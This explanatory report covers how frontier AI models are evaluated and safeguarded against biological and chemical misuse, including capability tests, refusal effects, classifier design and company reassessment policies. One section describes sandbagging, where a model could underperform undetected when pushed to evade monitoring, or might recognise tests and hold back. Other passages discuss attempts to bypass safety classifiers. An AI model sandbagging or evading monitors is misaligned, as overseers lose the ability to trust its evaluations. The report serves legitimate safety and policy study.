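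A planning exercise with a beneficial goal gave a less reassuring result. Five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. In this case, the model closed most of the gap between a trained biologist and a specialist, but CB-2 concerns the larger gap between a capable team and a handful of people in the world.

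The model scored high on most of the automated tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks that Anthropic uses for CB-1, which test whether a model can plan complex laboratory work from beginning to end. Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, the model scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55 on the same version of this test, but on an older version Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

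For CB-2, Anthropic used an RNA task from Dyno Therapeutics similar to the one OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind. Anthropic's model passed the mark, the 75th percentile of human scores, on both prediction and design. Its prediction score was above the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human prediction. The model also passed the mark on a second task, about proteins.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may have reached CB-1 and has not reached CB-2. Since the model had passed the marks on both CB-2 tasks, the second conclusion depends on weaknesses that people noticed when they worked with it:

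- It rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought new, and it kept returning to the same design however they prompted it.
- It accepted the user's framing instead of questioning it, and its plans were too optimistic until someone challenged them.
- It almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misreported what a paper had found.
- It gave guesses as firm figures, some of them wrong by a factor of ten or more, and ignored limits on space and staff.

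Reviewers found that users who knew the subject tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward. This is a good reason to think the model cannot yet replace a scarce expert, because a team without one would not know which parts of its output to distrust. But this weakness could shrink quickly. Better prompting and a better agent program already reduced some of the faults, although the lack of ideas remained. Anthropic holds its judgement "with some uncertainty" and gave Mythos 5.1 wider biological safeguards than those for weaker models such as Opus 5.

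### Objections to the Mythos 5.1 determination

Critics have generally attacked the evidence for the CB-2 verdict more than the verdict itself. Only three chemistry experts gave ratings, and their scores of 3, 3 and 0 are so far apart that a different panel could easily have left another impression. The experts may have tested different scenarios or had different skill in using the model, but three ratings are too few to tell which.

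OpenAI, like Anthropic, relied on a small panel. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, it invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous ideas using a version without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone at an early stage who lacked specialist knowledge. According to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, the experts found the model weak at combining known concepts into new threats. This agrees with what Anthropic's reviewers found, and the same finding from separate panels at two companies is better evidence than either panel alone. However, both companies were judging their own products, and few people are qualified to do this work.

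Another objection is that Anthropic may not have brought out the model's best performance. On the RNA task, people had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens, which may have cost much less than a skilled scientist's time. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and reports from eight earlier attempts by another model. This shows that the basic score was not the model's limit, though the reports, rather than the larger budget, may explain the improvement. Publishing scores at several budgets would be a simple remedy. OpenAI says in its August update on GPT-5.6 that it tests capabilities at the highest reasoning effort it offers, to get an upper bound.

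The objection about outside review is the most serious, because so much of the case rests on judgement. External experts joined the red-teaming, Frontier Design Group helped run the planning exercise, Dyno graded the RNA designs, and METR tested the model's ability to automate AI research. But Anthropic reports no independent assessment of whether the chemical and biological evidence, taken together, supports the verdict.

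Anthropic had already conceded part of this. It wrote that its automated tests are not sufficient for models of this class, that even experienced researchers find it difficult to draw out a model's full abilities, and that a problem with the model's helpful-only version had modestly reduced the company's confidence. It promised to fix that problem in future tests but did not commit to an outside review of the verdict.

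According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organisation received access to the model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. It tested versions built from the same underlying model with different safeguards. With the external classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests in one set of hazardous tasks, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them all under the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request.

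The versions with full safeguards blocked those requests throughout, so the missing refusals would not have affected ordinary users. They would have mattered if someone had bypassed the classifiers, or if OpenAI had switched the classifiers off for a trusted customer. SecureBio chose its own methods, though OpenAI advised it on how to get the best results from the model. The whole assessment took less than three weeks, which is too short for a study like the eight-week laboratory trial of novices.

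OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology and chemistry, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests for High separately from those for Critical. Some of the newest tests do not yet have a pass mark. In one, the model ran several weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms without human steering. Turner quotes OpenAI admitting that it does not yet know what result would be concerning. This test is the closest to the part of the Critical definition that mentions tools and equipment, so that part has no pass mark yet.

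### How refusals can hide ability

Refusals make a model's ability harder to measure, because it may refuse tasks it could have done. Suppose a released model is given 60 tasks, refuses 24 and solves 27 of the other 36. If the testers count refusals as failures, it scores 45%. If they leave refusals out, as SecureBio does, it scores 75%. Had it attempted every task, its score could have been anywhere from 45%, if it failed all the tasks it refused, to 85%, if it solved them all.

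The 75% figure is reliable only if the refused tasks are about as hard as the rest, which they often won't be. Safeguards tend to trigger on the most hazardous requests, which may also be the hardest. Different models also refuse different tasks, so two scores that exclude refusals may be based on different sets of questions.

Anthropic found that refusals lowered scores in its red-teaming, its trials with people and its automated CB-1 tests, so it took several of those results from a helpful-only version of the model. This removes most of the problem, but that version came from an earlier stage of training and still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic also suspects that it had worse judgement than the finished model. Removing the refusals may have damaged other abilities too, so the experts may have rated a somewhat weaker assistant than the one the company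 released.

This is less of a problem with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 because OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies mainly on controlling who can use it. The model still refuses malicious requests.

Models could also deliberately underperform without refusing, which researchers call sandbagging. This is harder to spot than a refusal because it looks like an honest failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, but this does not show that it tends to do so. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the newer model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that its scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly, and worries that the model may have recognised the tests and held back. He doubts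 that it deserves a Critical rating but is not confident. The small fall could equally be due to chance, as the reshuffled virology scores of the Claude models suggest.

### Testing one added tool

None of these tests was designed to measure what a plugin or connector adds. To measure this effect, testers give the same model the same tasks with and without the tool, keeping the instructions, time limit, computing budget and number of attempts the same. Otherwise, the result includes the effects of other differences, such as the extra rounds of revision in DRYLAB-Bench. Graders should not know which condition produced each answer.

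Testers can use proxy tasks, which need skills similar to those for dangerous tasks but would not help anyone cause harm. To test a protein-design tool, for example, they could ask the model to improve laundry enzymes or fluorescent markers. Testers can then publish the tasks and repeat the experiment in an ordinary laboratory.

Suppose the model solves 18 of 60 tasks without the tool and 33 of 60 with it. Its success rate rises from 30% to 55%, a gain of 25 percentage points. The usual approximation for the standard error of that difference is

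√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 60 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 60) = 0.087

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 17 points, on either side of the estimate, from about 8 to 42. The tool almost certainly helps, but the data are compatible with a modest benefit or a very large one. If the company had decided beforehand that a gain of 20 points would be concerning, this experiment would not settle whether the tool reached that threshold. Halving the width of the interval would require about four times as many tasks.

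The formula treats the two sets of results as independent. When the model attempts the same 60 tasks in both conditions, testers can estimate the gain more precisely by looking at the tasks where the outcome changed. If the model solved 15 tasks both times, 18 only with the tool and 3 only without it, the gain is still 25 points, but the interval narrows to roughly 11 to 39. The three tasks solved only without the tool are also worth examining, because they may show that the tool sometimes misleads the model.

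Testers should run the experiment on both a helpful-only version and the version they plan to release. The figures below for the release version are also invented.

| Version | Solved without the tool | Solved with the tool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 18 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 25 points |
| Released | 17 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 7 points |

Safeguards sometimes block harmless biology that resembles hazardous work, and requests that involve a design tool may trigger them more often. They hide most of the gain from the tool, so testing only the released version would make the tool seem to add little. On these tasks, an ordinary user would gain 7 points from the tool, while someone who gets past the safeguards or has permission to work without them could gain 25.

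The closest published example is the protein task in the Mythos 5.1 tests. Anthropic gave the model 1,000 unpublished variants of the outer shell of AAV, a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies, and asked how likely each was to assemble properly. In one condition the model could only reason and write code. In another it also had ESM-2, an AI model trained on protein sequences. In three more it had no ready-made protein model but could train its own on public data. It made eight attempts in each condition, with up to 24 hours of tool use and no internet access.

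The score is the chance that the model ranks a working shell above a faulty one, so guessing gives 0.5. Anthropic's threshold was the score of ESM-2 used alone in a simple way, and Mythos 5.1 beat it by reasoning without the tool. The experiment tests the model alone, the tool alone and the two together, and the score from guessing could serve as the baseline with neither. These four scores are enough to estimate the interaction between a current model and a biological tool, at least for this task and with no person involved. Anthropic plots the scores but does not calculate the interaction, because it wanted to know whether the model's own knowledge could outperform the tool.

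The lack of internet access made the comparison cleaner but less realistic. ESM-2 is free to download, and an agent with a connection might install it unprompted. Testers should withhold the tool from the model in the comparison condition if they want to measure what the tool can do. If they want to measure the difference a company makes by packaging it as an extension, they should let the model in that condition use anything it could get without the extension, and the gain will usually be smaller.

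The gain from a tool on harmless tasks may differ from its gain on harmful ones. Biological tools do worse on cases unlike their training data, and data on dangerous pathogens are often sparse, while many enzymes have a great deal of published data. A gain of 25 points on enzymes might therefore overstate the gain on a harmful task. It could also understate it if the harmful task depended more heavily on the step that the tool makes easier. Testers can narrow the uncertainty by using several kinds of harmless proxy task, including some with little published data, and checking whether the gain persists.

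## When an added tool calls for a new assessment, and whose duty it is

A company's pre-release tests cover a model and the tools it had at the time. Over the following months, the company may add connectors, other companies may offer their own, and users may write skills that nobody else has read. The test results may then no longer apply to the product people are using.

### What counts as a material change

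An added tool is a material change if it could alter the decision that the company based on its earlier tests. Another literature database would almost never do that, but a link to a cloud laboratory might, because the model could then carry out work that it could previously only describe. A tool can also be a material change without making the model more capable, for instance if it gives users a way around a safety classifier.

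Small additions are harder to judge. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of proxy tasks at launch, and the company has decided that 50% would be concerning. The company then adds one tool a month, and each raises the score by 4 points. No single tool looks material, but the fifth brings the score to 50%. The company will notice only if it compares the product with the version it first tested, rather than with last month's.

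OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes some allowance for later improvements. Testers are supposed to use the best agent software available at the time, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. In principle, a tool that was already public when OpenAI tested the model should not need a new assessment, because the tests should have accounted for it. But OpenAI's published tests of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did not measure what the company's own biology plugin adds.

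### Triggers in company policies and law

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. The current version of Anthropic's framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July.

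The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own policy, which the company was rewriting in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

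| Rules | Main trigger | Added tools and features | Modified models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses | Agents that substantially advance the frontier; "significant new features" that make existing reports inapplicable | Updates with unexpectedly large gains; releasing a model's weights or letting users fine-tune it, if existing reports no longer apply |
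| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The calendar: a report on all public models every three to six months | No specific trigger | A separate analysis of any public model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed |
| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined" | Uses or integrations that "materially increase risk" | Further training that materially changes capabilities |
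| SB 53, as OpenAI applies it | A transparency report for each covered model | OpenAI gives no separate trigger | OpenAI gives no separate trigger |

The last two rows give OpenAI's account of its duties. The Code and the statute may require more than one company's summary of them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to naming tool extensions, but its main trigger for a new assessment applies only when a change could plausibly bring the model to a threshold and the existing safeguards report does not already address the risks at that level. OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 High in biology and has safeguards for that level. A plugin that made GPT-5.5 more helpful to novices would therefore not require a new assessment unless it might bring the model to Critical or make the existing reports inapplicable. The framework has no threshold between High and Critical, so a model could become much more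 useful to novices without crossing one.

Anthropic relies mainly on regular reports. Its separate analysis applies to a more capable model, and Claude Science runs on existing models, so adding tools to it would not trigger an analysis unless Anthropic counted a model and its tools together. The regular reports cover the risks of the company's "models and actions", which should include launching a workbench. But each report has a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later. A tool launched the day after the cutoff could be in use for almost seven months before a report covered it.

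An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a rule better suited to gradual change. From October 2024, the company had to repeat its comprehensive assessment after a large increase in computing or after six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements". That phrase is broad enough to cover better tools as well as further training. The interval was originally three months, but Anthropic found that testing so often left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

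For the EU, OpenAI gives the example of a model's use or "integrations into OpenAI's systems" materially increasing risk. This clearly covers a plugin that OpenAI builds. A connector from another company would probably have to count as a change in the model's use. OpenAI also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but it will not consider an update necessary if:

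- the model's capabilities have not materially changed,
- it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or
- it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the Code's own test.

The first exception depends on whether "capabilities" includes what a model can do with its tools. If it does not, a model could gain access to a protein-design program and still pass the six-monthly check without an update, although the rule on integrations might require one.

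OpenAI's two documents also define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A chemistry tool that made a smaller attack easier could therefore be material under the second but not the first.

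All these arrangements leave the company to decide whether its own change is material. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the Preparedness Framework applies in doubtful cases, and the company's leaders make the final decision on safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, give risk reports final approval. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company, can request an outside review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements were sound.

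There are practical reasons to let the company decide whether a new tool calls for reassessment, since it knows the product best and outsiders could hardly review every new connector before launch. But the company also has a commercial reason to call a feature minor. It could at least publish a short explanation whenever it adds a scientific tool without reassessing the model, so that others could challenge the decision.

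### ChatGPT agent and the Life Sciences plugin

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, three months after it published the Preparedness Framework. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran says the agent combined two earlier products, deep research for long research tasks and Operator for using websites. The agent could also run code, analyse data and reach a user's email and files through connectors.

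OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology as a precaution. According to Teran, the company was concerned that the product might help beginners make or use dangerous biological materials and help experts create, modify and deploy known threats more easily. It expected successful misuse to take weeks or months of repeated requests, so its safeguards checked for patterns over time as well as single dangerous questions.

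The classification is a useful precedent because OpenAI applied it to a product with tools rather than to a model tested alone. But because it covered the whole product, it does not show how much the tools contributed.

The free Life Sciences Research plugin for Codex is a less obvious case. Its launch announcement mentioned no separate misuse assessment. On a developer page, OpenAI presents the plugin as a way to prioritise drug targets, which includes matching gene and disease names and retrieving genetic evidence.

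OpenAI could reasonably have decided that its framework did not require a new assessment. The plugin mostly helps a model find and organise public information, and its advertised skills do not include operating laboratory equipment. Codex users still send their requests to an OpenAI model, so the company can apply its usual safeguards. But the plugin brings together databases and tools that a novice might not know about, and its skills include instructions for using them. Testing the model on proxy tasks with and without the plugin would show whether this makes a meaningful difference.

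Whether a company reassesses a model should depend on what people can newly do with it, not on how the company packages the addition. If a company assessed only major named products, it could release the same set of connectors one at a time and never assess them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose to release a plugin to avoid an assessment.

OpenAI already counts tools as part of a model's ability in cybersecurity. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rates the Astra model Critical because "with the right tools and access" it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Critical level for biology has a similar clause about tools and equipment. Connecting a model to a cloud laboratory would therefore be a much stronger reason to reassess it against that level than connecting it to a set of databases.

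### Who can see and control an added tool

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy proposal on cybersecurity, OpenAI urges governments to make each party secure the systems it controls. The parties include model developers, companies that host models, users, and deployers, which are organisations that provide models or AI applications to others. The same principle is a sensible starting point for scientific tools, although the party with the most control over a tool may not know what someone is using it for.

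| Case | Model developer | Tool maker | Deploying organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's connector | Can see the query and result; can block or delist the connector | Can see queries but not the rest of the conversation; can change or withdraw the tool | Can know the user and project; can switch the connector off |
| A skill written by a user | Can see what the model reads, but not everything a script does on the user's machine; can block requests | Is the user | Can limit which skills staff install |
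| A tool on an open-weight model | Cannot see use on other people's computers; cannot recall the model | Can see and refuse queries only if it hosts the tool | Can monitor use if it hosts the model; may be just one person |
| Two harmless tools used together | Can see both if the user runs them through one account | Can see only its own tool | Can see the whole project if staff use its systems |

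The first two rows assume that the developer hosts the model, which gives it a good deal of control. In September, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reported that the company had blocked multiple accounts whose activity could have supported such work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, but leaves some external uses unmonitored.

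Privacy agreements can further limit what a developer sees. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep their data. If misuse takes weeks or months, as OpenAI expected with ChatGPT agent, a developer without records will find it hard to detect a pattern. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a plan to keep the records needed to detect misuse in cloud storage that the customer controls. This gives the deploying organisation more control over the evidence, and probably more responsibility for protecting it.

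Suppose a biotechnology company offers a connector to its protein-design service, and the model developer reviews it in March. In June the company replaces the design program with a much stronger one. The connector keeps the same name, description and input fields, so the developer may not notice the change. Only the tool maker is certain to know about it, so the tool maker should have to report it. The developer can make such reporting a condition of listing the connector.

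The developer should then carry out the assessment, because it is usually the only party with a helpful-only version of the model. The deploying organisation can rarely do this assessment itself, but it can decide whether its staff need the connector.

Nobody can assess a private skill before a user writes it, so the developer should assume during the original tests that competent users will write good instructions and scripts, and should give its testers time to do the same. Reassessment makes sense when many people start sharing a skill, or when monitoring shows that a new method greatly improves the model's results. If the user shares the skill publicly, the platform distributing it can also review or remove it. The user remains responsible for using the skill lawfully, though this does little to deter someone who already intends harm.

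When a tool is attached to an open-weight model, most of the developer's duty comes before the model's release. OpenAI cites releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that may require reassessment, and its testers are supposed to consider fine-tuning the model if the weights will become public. The developer should also test the model with the best available biological tools. After release, the developer can do little more than warn people about a new risk and change its next model.

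A powerful design tool may appear a year after the model it works best with. By then, only the tool's developer still has a release decision to make, so it should test the tool with the strongest open-weight models before publishing it. This may be a heavy burden for a small academic laboratory, so a government or funding body might have to pay for the tests. A developer that hosts the tool instead of publishing the code can still check its users and refuse requests.

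Two tools can be harmless separately but pose a risk in combination. Each maker could test its own tool properly and find nothing wrong, so the duty to assess the combination should fall mainly on whoever puts the tools together. For the tools that come with Claude Science, that is Anthropic. For a set that a university assembles itself, it is the university, with technical help from the developer.

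Adding one tool to a set of 60 creates 60 new pairs and 1,770 new groups of three, too many to test. Assessors can shorten the list by looking for tools whose outputs feed into one another, or which make different difficult steps of the same project easier. A later change to one tool could make a dismissed pair important, so assessors should record why they dismissed each pair.

A user can also run one tool through Claude and the other through an open-weight model. No company would then see both halves of the work, but a university might if the user did the project on its computers. The university could ask what the project was for and require a safety review before anyone took the results into a laboratory.

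## Safeguards inside the model and around its tools

When an assessment finds that a model or one of its tools could help someone cause mass harm, the developer can restrict what users get from it. Safeguards can act at several points between a user's question and a physical result, and each relies on different information.

| Safeguard | What it works from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The conversation | Who the user really is, and what they do elsewhere |
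| Safety classifier | Requests, replies and often the files and tool results that the model reads | The purpose of a request that looks like ordinary research |
| Routing to a weaker model | The classifier's decision | Anything the classifier missed, and any harm the weaker model could still assist |
| Check on a tool's input or output | The exact molecule or sequence | Hazards that nobody has recorded, and what the user does with the result |
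| Logs and later review | A series of requests and tool calls | Work on other companies' systems or on the user's own computer |
| Screening of DNA orders | The ordered sequence and the customer | The conversation behind the order, and projects that need no DNA |

The company that runs the model controls refusals, classifiers and routing. A tool maker may run its own checks, and a DNA supplier usually screens an order without knowing whether an AI model was involved.

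### Trained refusals

Developers train models to decline some requests. Because the model itself makes the judgement, it can consider the whole conversation. A question about a toxin is more worrying after the user has described a grudge than after a discussion of food safety. But the model must rely on what users say about who they are and why they are asking. When it works as an agent, it also handles many small steps, and a single step, such as predicting a protein's stability, may reveal nothing about the project's purpose.

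Refusals can also weaken from one version of a model to the next. SecureBio found this with an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which reliably blocked hazardous requests only when its classifiers were on. This is a good practical reason to have a second layer that does not depend on the model's refusals.

Refusal benchmarks such as BioTIER measure how a model responds to risky biological requests, not whether it could carry them out. A high refusal rate can be misleading by itself, because a model that refused every question about biology would get a perfect score. Suppose one model refuses 98 of 100 hazardous requests and 40 of 100 harmless ones, while another refuses 90 of the hazardous requests and 2 of the harmless ones. The second model turns away far fewer harmless requests but lets through eight more hazardous ones. Which model is better depends on how dangerous those eight requests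 are and whether another safeguard would catch them.

Benchmark scores also don't predict what share of real misuse a model would stop, because a benchmark uses a fixed sample of requests, while people who intend harm choose their own words and can try again. Testers need to state whether they ran the model alone or with its classifiers, since SecureBio got opposite results from the two setups.

### Safety classifiers

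Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds a safety classifier. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules for what content the classifier should allow or block. They use these rules to produce training examples, train the classifier on them, and test whether it catches harmful requests without blocking too many harmless ones.

The rules divide biology into harmful, dual-use and benign content. The classifier should block the first two, but it can't separate them perfectly from the third, so Anthropic also blocks a safety margin of content that is very likely benign. A wider margin catches more borderline misuse but also blocks more benign questions from students and patients.

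Classifiers matter particularly for tool extensions because much of what an agent reads comes from its tools. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on Fable models cover files, memory, web search results and content from connectors, as well as the user's latest message. The checks therefore apply to hazardous documents that a connector retrieves, but they can also block a harmless question because of a paper the model found.

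Classifiers have to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it reported more than 1,000 hours of outside testing in which nobody found a universal way past the safeguards, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Those results were for cybersecurity, and the announcement gave no comparable figures for biology. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every such bypass. It aims to make any that remain so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely, so the classifiers depend partly on good monitoring.

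### Why most flagged users are legitimate

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag legitimate users if misuse is rare. Suppose a model receives a million biology requests, of which 10 come from people planning serious harm. If the classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag about 10,000 legitimate requests and 9 or 10 harmful ones. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the AI companies knows the real ones.

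| | Harmful | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9.5 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 989,990 |

About one flagged request in 1,050 is harmful. The general formula, where p is the share of requests that are harmful, s is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches and f is the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags, is

Share of flags that are harmful = s × p ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

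Catching every harmful request would barely change the result, because the classifier would still flag 10,000 legitimate requests along with the 10 harmful ones. Reducing false alarms helps more. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate requests instead of 1%, there would be about 105 legitimate flags for each harmful one. For half the flags to be harmful, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 legitimate requests.

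A developer can improve these odds by checking flagged requests again. Suppose a slower and more expensive classifier checks all 10,000 or so, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That leaves about 109 requests, few enough for people to read, of which eight or nine are harmful, or about one in 13. The second check would miss about one harmful request that the first had caught. The calculation also assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because they will often flag the same legitimate requests.

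False alarms also add up for each user. A biologist who makes 200 requests a month, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm that month (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Banning people after a single flag would soon remove most regular users. A milder response, such as passing the request to a less capable model, makes more sense when most of the people the classifier flags are legitimate users.

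### The Claude Fable 5 restrictions

Anthropic used that milder response for Claude Fable 5. At the model's release in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. If a classifier fired, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic called this a "fallback" and argued that an answer from Opus was far better for the user than a refusal from Fable.

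The company's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions. It no longer trusted the narrow approach because it was concerned that well-resourced groups might use its models for highly risky research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work. As an example of this improvement, it cited an AAV shell test like the one it later gave Mythos 5.1. The new models beat specialised protein models by reasoning alone, although no one had trained them for the task. A similar skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

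Anthropic knew that these restrictions would catch many harmless questions, but it chose them over waiting for a more precise classifier, which it says would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Programmers and office workers got Fable 5 sooner as a result, though the restrictions affected biologists most.

The published averages don't show how often the safeguards interrupted people who used the model for biology. At launch, all the classifiers together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. But if 3% of all sessions were about biology and the classifier blocked every one, the average could still be below 5%.

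After the launch, Anthropic suspended and later restored access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version of the same model for vetted users. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* also reports that export controls on Mythos 5 ended and that the US government approved its return to a set of American organisations.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a revised biology classifier. Staff had rewritten its constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and clinicians could get more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged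 that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic has described the 85% figure in two ways, and the difference matters for judging the original classifier. The August announcement applied it to biology-related fallbacks in general, while *Made with Fable 5.1*, published a month later, applied it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the first description is right, at least 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks in the tests came from questions that Anthropic now considers safe for Fable to answer, and at most 15 came from the dual-use research it still restricts. If the second is right, the classifier has become much better with everyday questions, but the figure doesn't show what mix of requests it used to block.

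Later releases have kept the main restriction. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, questions about life-science research and development still went to Opus models. The help page, which now also covers Fable 5.2, lists drug design alongside virology, toxicology and molecular design. It says that a large fraction of dual-use biology requests may fall back, and recommends against using Fable models for professional biology. It dates the biology classifier's last update to August. Six months after the launch, the model again answers most biology questions from students and patients, but not those from working biologists without special access.

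### The dispute over blocked research

Customers complained about the safeguards, and Anthropic listed safeguards, price and data retention as subjects of feedback that it wanted Fable 5.1 to address. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

Scientists have good reason to object to this system, because they lose the strongest model on the difficult biology where it would be most useful. In Claude's apps, a conversation that falls back to Opus stays there until the user switches back. Developers who build agents on the company's API have to set up fallbacks in advance, or a blocked request stops. A long analysis may therefore switch models partway through or end before it is complete.

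Researchers may also have to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic says it charges for requests that its biology classifier stops before the model has produced anything, but not for similar blocks in some other categories, including cybersecurity. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic also says biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates.

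That claim depends on what counts as a false positive. Anthropic uses the term for cases where the classifier flags content that its rules allow, and under those rules it should block dual-use research. An honest virologist who gets sent to Opus is therefore not a false positive, despite having done nothing wrong. The false-positive rate could fall to zero without restoring the virologist's access.

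Anthropic replies that nobody can reliably tell an honest virologist from a dangerous one by reading a request. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. People with harmful aims know this and can present their work as ordinary research. Anthropic also cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. It accepts blocking many researchers because the harm could be catastrophic if even one person with harmful aims succeeded.

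This is a reasonable defence of restricting virology, but it was a much weaker defence of blocking questions about symptoms. By revising the classifier after two months, Anthropic accepted that it could do better. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which users should get answers, and better classification can't settle it because both virologists may send identical text. Anthropic proposes to check who users are and relax the safeguards for those it has vetted.

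How much safeguards hinder research also depends on the work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of research tasks for agents, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The loss is small across a broad set of tasks, but it could be far larger for a laboratory that mainly designs proteins.

### How much protection a weaker model gives

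Routing protects people only if the fallback model is much less useful for causing harm. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was, but its general models keep improving. On a 24-hour test of designing protein binders, Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. Both scores are higher than the 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, which the company had restricted to vetted users just months earlier.

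Binder design is a beneficial skill, and a small gap on one test does not mean the models are equally dangerous. Biology requests to Fable currently fall back to Opus 5 rather than Opus 5.5, and Opus models have safeguards of their own. Still, if each new Opus model matches the Mythos model before it, sending risky requests to the latest Opus will soon give little protection. The company would have to either keep an older model as the fallback, which would frustrate researchers more each year, or put stricter classifiers on Opus too.

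Known attempts at misuse have mostly involved the weaker models. A September report by Anthropic (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse. The operations used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case in the report involved a Fable or Mythos model. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five case studies of biological research that could have helped someone develop a weapon. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in response.

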